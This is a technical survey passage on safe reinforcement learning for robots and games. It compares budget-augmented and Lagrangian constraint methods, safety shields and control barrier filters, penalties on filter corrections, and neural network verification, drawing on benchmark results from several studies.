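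Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, showed that learners do exploit safety limits that apply only to the average cost. They built a task in which a motor balances a double pendulum and better performance tends to raise the safety cost. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the budget of 40 on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some runs it behaved much like a learner with no constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every policy update, had the same problem.

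Their own method gives each run its own budget and adds what is left of it to the state. Without discounting, as in their experiments, the remaining budget starts at $z_0=d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. Once $z$ is negative, the program replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty at every remaining step. For example, a vehicle that has used 24 of its 25 permitted steps above the limit has a $z$ of 1, and the policy can learn to drive more carefully from then on. "The total cost of this run never exceeds 25" is a safety condition, and $z$ plays the same part as the automaton's state in the product construction, so the counter has to keep running after training.

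Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each policy on 100 episodes. In a pendulum task with a budget of 30, their method stayed within the budget in every test episode with all three learning algorithms they tried, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. They describe their policies as safe with probability 1, but the test cannot establish this, because 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6 percent. In a harder navigation task, their method went over budget in a few episodes, and the Lagrangian methods did so far more often.

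The counter mattered most when starting positions varied. Without it, the double-pendulum policy left part of its budget unused and did worse at the task. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because networks have trouble learning such large values when the task's own costs lie between 0 and 1.

A policy that takes its remaining budget as an input can also work with a budget it did not have in training. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, but exceeded the limit in some episodes. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limit more reliably. These results do not show that the policies generalize to new dangers.

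### A multiplier for every state

Even a budget per run allows some violations. A stricter alternative requires that no violation ever follows from any starting state. A single multiplier applies the same penalty in every state, which tends to make the policy too cautious in safe states and too bold in dangerous ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore train a second neural network that outputs a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each state $x$ (*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

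Earlier networks that set a multiplier for each state oscillated badly. Raising the multiplier in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. The network can also lose the correct penalty for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting it.

The new method makes two changes. Let $F(x)$ be the expected discounted number of violating steps from state $x$ onwards. First, the method adds $\tfrac{\rho}{2}F(x)^2$ to the existing penalty $\lambda(x)F(x)$ in the policy's loss, where $\lambda(x)$ is the multiplier and $\rho$ is a coefficient that the program raises during training. The effective weight on a violation is then $\lambda(x)+\rho F(x)$. For example, with $\lambda(x) = 0.5$, $\rho = 5$ and $F(x) = 0.4$, the weight is 2.5 even before the multiplier is updated. Second, the program trains the multiplier network to output this weight, 2.5 in the example, for that state.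 The older method only adjusted the network's parameters in the direction of a larger multiplier, which has unpredictable effects on the outputs for other states.

In eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, the new method had the best overall combination of return and cost among the eight algorithms compared, and it oscillated less than its predecessor. The multipliers around obstacles also rose with the robot's speed, as the robot needed more room to brake. They rose even at speeds that the robot had rarely reached in training.

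In the experiments, the researchers relaxed the strict requirement and allowed $F$ to be as large as 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state still passes if one violating step is certain to follow 230 steps later. The proof that the method converges to the best safe policy also assumes that the return is concave in the policy, that the violations are convex in it, and that the networks can represent any function exactly. Neural-network policies do not generally meet these assumptions.

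### When no fixed weighting is right

All of these methods search for the right weight on the cost. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-state example in which no weight singles out the right policy.

A robot moves between a base $R_0$ and two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, that it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability in every state. The robot then spends a third of its time in each place, and no policy can do better, because the two requirements leave at most a third for the base.

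If weights replace the requirements, the robot earns 1 point per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ in the first region and $\lambda_2$ in the second.

| Weights | Policy with the highest reward |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base at every opportunity, so half the time is spent there |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$ | Stay in $R_1$ forever |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and larger than $\lambda_1$ | Stay in $R_2$ forever |
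| Both exactly 1 | Any policy |

The policies in the first three rows all break a requirement. The right policy earns the maximum only when both weights are 1, but every other policy then earns it too, so the reward does not favor the right one.

This result is consistent with the theorem that a finite penalty can make the best policy safe, because that theorem is about events that must never happen. The number of violations cannot be less than zero, so policies without violations are at one end of the range, and a large enough weight makes one of them the best. A target of a third of the time is in the middle of the range, where the best policy switches from one extreme to the other as the weight changes. Likewise, in the brake example, the right mixture of fast and slow driving is among the best policies only at a multiplier of about 55,600, where every other mixture is equally good.

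If the designer sets the budget to zero, the constraint again requires that violations never occur. The measured cost then cannot be below the budget, so the plain update can only raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged. In a deterministic environment, the multiplier can rise past the theorem's threshold. But if exploration or chance keeps causing violations, it grows without limit.

In the three-state example, when the budgets are in the middle of the range, the multiplier for a region rises while the robot neglects it, until the policy switches from leaving that region at once to staying there. The multiplier then falls, and the policy switches back. The robot's time, added up over all these policies, meets the requirements, although no single policy does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, and the program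 keeps updating the multipliers and acting on the best policy for them, the sequence of actions meets the requirements with probability 1. Its reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the step size.

An engineer therefore cannot stop training and expect the current policy to be right. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the multipliers as part of its input, and they keep updating the multipliers after training. The multipliers record how far behind the robot is on each requirement. In a larger test, a simulated robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps. Such a policy has not internalized its constraint, because it meets the requirements only while an outside program keeps measuring the shortfall.

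### How often trained policies exceed the budget

The first widely used benchmark for these methods was OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The robot is a simple point, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged "Doggo". The 18 environments with constraints place the hazards and goals at random in every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorizing where they are.

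Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on all 18 environments, with three training runs each. An episode lasted 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the episode's cost, and the budget was 25. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions per second, the same budget would allow 2.5 seconds of speeding in every 100 seconds. The table gives the results at the end of training as a fraction of those for ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost.

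| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed 97 to 98 percent of the excess but also reduced the return by two thirds or more. With the Doggo robot, PPO with a multiplier had a return of zero. Ordinary PPO had taught the same robot to walk to its goals, so the constrained version kept to its budget largely by failing to do the task. CPO kept more of the return but exceeded the budget in nearly every environment.

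These tests are harder for a policy than a grid world with a fixed layout. But the random layouts in training and evaluation come from the same distribution, with the same kinds and numbers of hazards. Ray and colleagues suggested testing transfer by moving policies from the easier environments to the more crowded ones, but did not run that test.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) is the largest study of the multiplier itself. It covers eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite of the same kind. In four, a point robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, a jointed robot has to move fast without breaking a speed limit. Spoor and colleagues first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, repeating the training ten times for each. The multiplier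 that brought the cost to a given budget differed widely between tasks, and results varied greatly between runs with the same multiplier.

How much a budget reduces return depends on the task and on the size of the budget. In the Goal task, where the robot has to reach a series of targets, policies trained with the plain update had an average return of 6.6 with a budget of 10 and 22.8 with a budget of 25. In the Circle task, raising the budget from 10 to 25 made almost no difference to the return.

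Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier with the plain update at a step size of 0.035 and with a PID update. They tested each method with two budgets per task, for a total of 16 settings, again with ten runs each. They averaged the costs over the last 5 percent of training.

| Multiplier | Settings with an average cost over budget | Largest excess | Settings with the highest return among methods within budget |
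|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 7 of 16 | 27% | 2 |
| Plain update | 4 of 16 | 11% | 7 |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 175% | 6 |

Across all three methods, the average cost was over budget in 18 of 48 cases, and in one setting no method stayed within the budget. The plain update did best, and its excesses were small. At a budget of 25, its four failures had average costs between 25.4 and 27.8. The "best" fixed multiplier did poorly partly because Spoor and colleagues read its value off a smoothed curve. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the multiplier changes the cost a lot.

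The PID figures are a weak test of the method. Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration, with no derivative term and the other two constants set to 0.0001. At a cost of 50 and a budget of 25, the integral term needs 400 updates to raise the multiplier by 1, while the plain update needs two. The largest PID excess, an average cost of 27.5 against a budget of 10, may have occurred because the multiplier had not risen far enough. Sootla and colleagues also tried PID control in their own tasks. It made training more stable, but the final policies were about as good as those from the plain update.

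The average cost can be within budget even when some training runs exceed it. In a speed-limit task with a budget of 25, the plain update had an average cost of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 15.1 across ten runs. Costs cannot be negative, so at least one run must have exceeded the budget to produce a spread that wide. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. This would make each run more likely to end within the real limit, but in a task like Goal, the policy would lose much of its return.

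## Learning from the corrections of a safety filter

A learner trained with a penalty or a multiplier has to break the rule to learn the consequences, and the trained policy may still exceed the allowed level of violations. A safety filter prevents violations during training by replacing unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out, and engineers can also train the policy on these corrections. Some researchers do this so they can remove the filter after training, while others argue for keeping it.

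### How a filter picks the replacement

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a filter called a shield from a temporal logic formula. A program combines the formula's automaton with a coarse model of the environment that lists everything that could happen next. The result is a game between the learner, which picks actions, and an opponent, which picks the worst outcome the model allows. The program then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the learner can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does. This is the viability kernel for a worst-case environment. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome stays in the winning region.

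One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed.

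A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each decision, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if necessary, as a ModelPlex monitor with a fallback does.

A control barrier function is designed for continuous quantities such as speed. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe, and the filter enforces

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

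where the designer chooses the rate $\alpha>0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all.

For the vehicle at speed $v$ and distance $d$ before the 10 m/s sign, $h=100+6d-v^2$ works, because it is non-negative exactly in the viability kernel and full braking keeps it constant. With acceleration $a$, it changes at the rate $-2v(3+a)$, so the condition becomes

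$$a\le\frac{\alpha h}{2v}-3.$$

With $\alpha=2$, a vehicle at 20 m/s may hold its speed 60 m from the sign. At 55 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 50 m it must brake fully. A shield would instead let the vehicle hold its speed until the last moment and then require full braking.

Either filter can fail if its model is wrong. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier that ignored a limit on acceleration. A simulated point had to stay within one unit of the centre, while the reward drew it outwards. With $\alpha=0.5$, the filter kept 99.95 percent of runs safe. With $\alpha=3$, it let the point approach the edge too fast to stop, and no run was safe.

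### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the vehicle reaches the 50 m mark, the policy proposes holding its speed, and the filter brakes instead. The reward that follows is the result of braking, so the designer has to decide what the learner should record about holding speed. There are three common choices:

- **Update only the action that was carried out.** The learner then gets no evidence about holding speed at 50 m. A neural network will probably give it a high value anyway, because holding speed worked well at 55 m. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an unsafe action can look like a safe alternative for this reason.
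- **Give the proposed action the reward that followed.** Holding speed and braking then look equally good at 50 m, because both lead to braking.
- **Penalize the proposal.** The learner gets a negative signal for holding speed, although no violation took place.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss giving an unsafe proposal the reward or penalizing it, and conclude that the shield has to stay on in both cases. The best policy can include unsafe proposals if they get the reward. With a penalty, the learner may learn to avoid them, but this isn't guaranteed.

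A penalty can also make a learner perform worse at its task. In one of their experiments, a robot in a grid world had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or another robot. Some learners proposed a single action per step, while others ranked three actions and the shield took the first safe one. Only the learner that ranked its actions and received no penalty found the shortest route. The others settled on a worse one. The penalty does not change which behaviour is best, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself. But while exploring, a learner triggers the penalty mostly near the boundary, which may make it avoid good routes there.

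The penalty can be the same for every correction, like the penalty for a yes-or-no verdict, or it can grow with the size of the correction, like a penalty based on a margin.

### One correction in two dimensions

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a barrier filter with a graded penalty. In their navigation task, a robot moves in a plane and can change its velocity instantly. The barrier function $h$ is its clearance from the nearest obstacle or wall. Let $g$ be the gradient of $h$, which points directly away from that obstacle. If the policy proposes velocity $v$, the filter carries out

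$$v^{\text{safe}}=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } g\cdot v\ge-\alpha h\\[4pt] v+\dfrac{-\alpha h-g\cdot v}{\|g\|^2}\,g & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line is the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. Because it is a single formula, the program needn't solve an optimization problem at every step, which saves time when it runs 4,096 simulations in parallel. The simulator advances time in discrete steps, so the robot can still come slightly closer than the condition allows. Yang and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as the steps get shorter.

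The penalty depends on the proposal:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(g\cdot v+\alpha h,\;0\big)+\Big(e^{-\|v-v^{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2}-1\Big).$$

The minimum is the margin of the barrier condition when that margin is negative, and zero otherwise. Qian and Mitsch's logical constraint reward ignores positive margins in the same way. The exponential part falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows. The navigation task uses $\sigma=0.5$ and multiplies the whole penalty by 100.

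Suppose an obstacle is directly to the robot's right with a clearance of 1 m, and $\alpha=1$ per second. Then $g=(-1,0)$, and the robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy proposes $(2,1)$, meaning 2 m/s to the right and 1 m/s forward, then $g\cdot v=-2$, which is 1 below the minimum of $-1$. The filter therefore adds $1\times(-1,0)$, and the robot executes $(1,1)$, which slows its approach to the obstacle without changing its forward speed.

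| Proposed velocity | Executed velocity | Barrier margin | Exponential part | Penalty after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.10 | −0.04 | −14 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −1.00 | −0.98 | −198 |
| (4, 1) | (1, 1) | −3.00 | −1.00 | −400 |

All four proposals produce the same motion. Without the penalty, they would also earn the same reward, so training would not favor $(1,1)$ over $(4,1)$.

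### Switching the filter off

Yang and colleagues trained one policy with both the filter and the penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. They placed the start, goal and obstacles at random, and tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Reached the goal, filter on (%) | Reached the goal, filter off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
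| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the policy trained with neither. The table of proposals suggests that this is because it never collided during training. If it steered straight at an obstacle, the filter would slow it down. The policy trained with neither did collide, and when it did, it lost a point and the reward for any further progress.

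Nearly all of what the policy learned therefore came from the penalty. Adding the filter raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that chance alone can produce in 1,000 tests. The filter did prevent violations during training and made learning faster. It may also have helped the policy handle disturbances. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's velocity, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter reached the goal in 91.7 percent of runs with the filter off, compared with 87.6 percent for penalty-only training. The researchers give one figure per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

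In *CBF-RL*, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent, even though the test environments were of the same kind as those in training. These figures support a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that the policy internalizes the safety constraints and is safe to deploy without a filter. The failures may include runs that ended short of the goal without a collision.

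Removing a filter after training can still make sense, because the real robot may lack the measurements the filter requires. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to climb stairs. Their barrier is the distance between the swinging foot and the next step, which the simulator can supply exactly. The real robot climbed without any view of the stairs, so a filter could not have used this distance. The trained policy climbed steps 0.3 m high without a filter, while a policy trained without the barrier method caught its feet and stumbled. The researchers had also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on foot forces, so this demonstration may not isolate the barrier's contribution.

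### The Snake experiments

Results from a computer game look less favourable to penalizing corrections. Könighofer and colleagues used a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At every crossing, the shield uses a model checker to calculate, for each corridor, the lowest achievable probability of a collision soon afterwards. It blocks corridors whose risk is above a threshold, but if all of them are above it, the shield permits the safest one.

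The researchers trained four versions of a deep Q-learning player with a reward that encouraged it to take risks. Each version earned 100 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat. Two versions also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. All four then played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with a strict shield.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield | Wins lost by removing it |
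|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Shield and penalty, 1% risk threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield and penalty, 50% risk threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the strict shield on, no version lost through a collision, and all four won about equally often. The large differences without the shield therefore come mainly from collisions, not from skill at the rest of the game.

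In both studies, a policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse after the filter was removed than a policy trained without a filter. Adding a penalty to the filter helped in both. In the navigation task, the policy trained with the filter and the penalty did far better than the one trained with neither (92.7 against 51.4 percent), but in Snake, the player trained without a filter still did best.

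Part of the difference lies in the size of the collision penalty for the unprotected learners. In Snake, the penalty for a collision was as large as the reward for a win. In the navigation task, it was one point, while a single full-speed step towards the goal earned 20. The penalty for the proposal $(2,1)$ in the worked example is almost 200 times the collision penalty. The 51.4 percent may therefore reflect a weak collision penalty more than the absence of a barrier. A heavier collision penalty might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not include one.

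This explains the strong unshielded player but not the poor results of the penalized ones. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield penalizes actions that only might lead to a collision later, which makes the connection harder to learn. Their two thresholds allow a rough test of this. The player with the 50 percent threshold should have learned more, because it was penalized only for very dangerous actions, but it won 741 games while the player with the 1 percent threshold won 776. In a second experiment with a more cautious player, the penalty clearly reduced collisions only with the 1 percent threshold. These results don't support the suggestion, although the test is imperfect because a shield with the 50 percent threshold also blocks fewer actions and so gives the player fewer penalties to learn from.

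Another possible cause is the sudden jump in the penalty. In Snake, under the strict threshold, a corridor with a 0.9 percent risk brings no penalty, while one with a 1.1 percent risk brings a penalty of 100 points. A neural network tends to smooth out such a jump, as it does at the kernel's boundary, and misjudge the actions on either side. The penalty in CBF-RL avoids the jump because it starts at zero on the boundary and grows from there.

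The shield's decisions are also harder to predict in Snake. The robot in the plane only has to recognize the nearest obstacle and its own speed towards it, whereas the snake's risk depends on the positions of both bodies and on the moves the opponent could make over many steps. The two studies also used different learning algorithms. Training a Snake player with a penalty proportional to the risk, while keeping everything else the same, would show how much the form of the penalty matters.

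### Removing the filter gradually

The Snake players could not adapt, because the researchers removed the shield only for testing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) removed it during training and let the policy keep learning.

They used six small grid worlds in which the learner sees only part of its situation. For example, it has to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots whose exact positions are uncertain. A program tracks every state the learner could be in, given what it has observed so far, and the shield permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In some runs, the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. In others, they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

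| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The counts are averages over the six grid worlds, with at most one violation per episode. When the shield was suddenly removed, the policy broke the rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. It still ended with half as many violations as the policy that never had a shield, so it kept some of what it had learned with the shield.

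Removing the shield gradually led to about a hundredth as many violations after training as removing it suddenly. Carr and colleagues explain that with a partly active shield, the learner occasionally takes an unsafe action and receives a negative reward. It can correct these mistakes one at a time while the shield still protects most of its steps and it keeps reaching its goals. The partly active shield accounts for some of the low count during training, so the count after training is better evidence.

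These results fit those from the navigation task and Snake. A policy learns to avoid unsafe actions if proposing them has a negative consequence during training, either a penalty on the correction or the violation itself. Gradually removing the shield works without a penalty on corrections, but it requires some real violations, which may be acceptable in a simulator and unacceptable on a road. In these experiments, the policy also kept the record of its possible states after the shield stopped enforcing safe actions.

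A penalty for $(2,1)$ does not tell the learner that $(1,1)$ would have been acceptable, although the filter has already computed it. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train directly on this. Their network learns to copy demonstrations instead of maximizing a reward. After every step towards the demonstrated actions, the program takes several steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones:

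$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\pi_\theta(x_i)-\hat u_i\big\|^2.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's action in training state $x_i$, and $\hat u_i$ is that action after the filter's correction.

All states share one set of network parameters, so a correction in one state also shifts the actions in others. If the program computes the targets once and keeps them fixed, the network may be unable to match them all, and training can stall with some actions still unsafe. Recomputing the targets at every step avoids this problem under the paper's assumptions.

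In a simulated car race without a filter, plain imitation broke a constraint in 15 percent of episodes and the new method in 1 percent. Their lap times were the same. A weighted penalty, at its best setting, broke a constraint in about six times as many episodes as the new method. Cao and Borrelli note that the racing task does not meet the conditions of their proof, and attribute the gain to the data the program collected during training.

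### Keeping the filter for good

If the filter can stay in place, the policy does not need to learn the safety conditions itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit what the policy can achieve, contrary to a common objection. A perfect filter always returns a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. An action counts as safe if it keeps the system in the viability kernel with certainty.

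Comparing two quantities in any state of the kernel shows why. Let $V_{\text{safe}}$ be the highest return of any policy that always stays in the kernel, and let $V_{\text{filter}}$ be the highest return of any policy whose actions pass through the filter.

1. The filter never changes the actions of a safe policy. Every safe policy therefore earns the same return with the filter as without it, and $V_{\text{filter}}\ge V_{\text{safe}}$.
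2. Whatever a policy proposes, the filter carries out only safe actions. The policy and the filter together therefore behave like a safe policy, and $V_{\text{filter}}\le V_{\text{safe}}$.

A learner that finds the best policy in the filtered environment also has the best safe behaviour, provided the same filter stays on. The filter acts as part of the environment, and the task reward needs no safety term. The proof also assumes that training starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules do not change over time.

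The theorem covers the best policy but not how quickly a learner finds it, and it holds only if the filter blocks nothing unnecessarily. In Jiang and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, an overly strict shield lowered the average reward. Requiring certainty can also be too strict. In the failing-brakes example, a perfect filter would keep the vehicle parked.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, using learned filters because the exact kernel was too hard to compute. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and permits the action if the car can still stop safely. Training with this filter produced no violations in either task across five runs. The other filter uses a network's estimate of whether the state is safe, and it allowed some violations. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded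 that of ordinary training and of CPO. However, the walls and pillars stayed in the same places in every episode.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. They tested the approach with simulated four-legged robots that try to reach a touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained some robots with a learned filter and others with standard safety methods, then also tested the standard robots with the same filter added after training.

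| Training | Filter in the test | Wins, symmetric game (%) | Safe episodes, symmetric game (%) | Wins, attack and defence (%) | Safe episodes, attack and defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | yes | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | no | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Episode ends at a violation | yes | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | no | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
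| Fixed penalty | yes | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| Multiplier | no | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Multiplier | yes | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |
| CPO | no | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| CPO | yes | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made every standard robot safer and changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the game with separate attackers and defenders, it lowered the win rates of three of the four by 10 to 22 points, and one of those three became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to override. In Snake, players trained with a shield did badly without it. Policies adapt to training with or without a filter, so adding or removing one afterwards can harm them.

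The table also shows that a learned filter does not prevent every violation, since 10 to 12 percent of the episodes with the filter-trained robots still included one. On real hardware against a human opponent, the robot scored in seven of ten attacks and held the line in seven of ten defences. It stayed safe in eight of the attacks and nine of the defences.

*FAITH* applies the same principle to a humanoid with 29 joints that has to walk without entering areas reserved for people. A second network learns to correct the task policy's actions, and the task policy trains with these corrections in place. In simulation, the robot stayed out of the reserved areas in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.37 percent without a filter, and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. A much simpler barrier filter, added to the ordinary walking policy after training, achieved 99.71 percent with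 practically the same return. The benefit of training with the filter was clearer in a simulated driving task, where training the policy without it cut the return from 19.2 to 9.0.

This filter can also handle situations where no action is safe and a perfect filter is therefore undefined. It then moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, for example, the humanoid gives up its balance and falls away from the reserved area. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned filter provides no formal guarantee.

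The case for a permanent filter therefore depends on whether it will work in operation, which requires accurate sensors, enough computing time and a model that fits the real system. If the filter fails, the system relies on a policy that may never have learned to avoid danger, like the one that succeeded only 38.7 percent of the time after filter-only training. Designers who expect to keep the filter can reduce this risk by penalizing corrections in training. In the navigation task, the policy trained this way matched the filter-only policy when the filter was on and reached the goal more than twice as often when it was off.

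## Verifying the trained network and training on its failures

An engineer who wants to run a policy without a filter needs evidence about situations that the tests did not cover. Neural network verification checks a property for every input in a region at once. If the property fails, the verifier can return inputs that violate it, and a training program can use them.

### Checking a whole region

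Suppose a small network controls the brakes of the vehicle at 20 m/s. Its input $x$ is the number of metres the vehicle has travelled since it was 55 m from the sign. The network has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-3),\qquad \text{braking}=h_1-h_2.$$

The braking rises from 0 at 55 m to 3 m/s² at 52 m and stays at 3 m/s² from then on. An engineer wants to prove that it is at least 2 m/s² between 52 m and 48 m, that is, for every $x$ from 3 to 7.

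The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range through the network one unit at a time. The first unit lies between 3 and 7 and the second between 0 and 4, so the output lies between 3 − 4 = −1 and 7 − 0 = 7.

The true output is 3 throughout, so the lower bound of −1 is a false alarm. It combines the first unit's value at 52 m with the second unit's value at 48 m, but a vehicle can't be at both positions at once. The bounds always contain every output the network can produce, so a lower bound of 2 or more would prove that the output never falls below 2, while a smaller one leaves the question open.

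The usual remedy is to split the region into pieces. For a piece $w$ metres wide, the lower bound here is $3-w$. Two pieces of 2 m give a bound of 1, and four pieces of 1 m give a bound of 2, which proves the property. If the engineer had asked for 2.9 m/s², the verifier would have needed 40 pieces. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so cutting each of ten inputs into four gives more than a million.

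Many current verifiers track a formula for each unit as well as its range. Both units are active for every $x$ from 3 to 7, so the output is $x-(x-3)=3$, and the false alarm disappears without any splitting. If a unit switches on or off inside the region, the verifier has to enclose the unit's output between straight lines or treat the on and off cases separately, and $n$ such units can produce up to $2^n$ cases. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that verification is NP-hard and that exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

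### From one decision to a whole drive

The braking check covers a single decision. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still break a safety condition later, because small errors add up. To cover a whole run, a verifier can bound the network's actions, then the states they lead to, then the next actions, and so on. Each step starts from bounds that are already too wide. Mitsch writes that in practice this limits guarantees to a few seconds.

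Mitsch proposes dividing the work between a theorem prover and a network verifier. The theorem prover shows once that any controller whose actions satisfy a certain condition is safe for unlimited time. The network verifier then only has to show that the network's actions always satisfy that condition. For the vehicle, it would be enough to prove that, from every distance and speed in the viability kernel, the network's action keeps the vehicle inside the kernel.

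This kind of check can distinguish the two policies in the bridge example, which the training record could not. If the region includes signs on the near side of the bridge, the policy that slows only after the bridge does not pass. If the region includes only signs just after the bridge, both policies pass. A pass proves that the condition holds throughout the stated region, in the stated model. It does not explain the network's behaviour or cover inputs outside the region, so the engineer has to think of the near side of the bridge before the verifier can check it.

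### The share of a region that fails

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a network that fails at one point and a network that fails almost everywhere. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore compute a violation rate, the share of the input region in which the property fails. Their program uses a verifier to check whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If both kinds exist, it cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. It then adds up the sizes of the pieces in which every input is a violation. In their example, a network with two inputs should never give a negative output, but its output is negative at 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, a violation rate of 87.7 percent. Exact counting is even harder than finding one violation, so they also offer a randomized method that gives a lower bound on the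 rate with a stated confidence.

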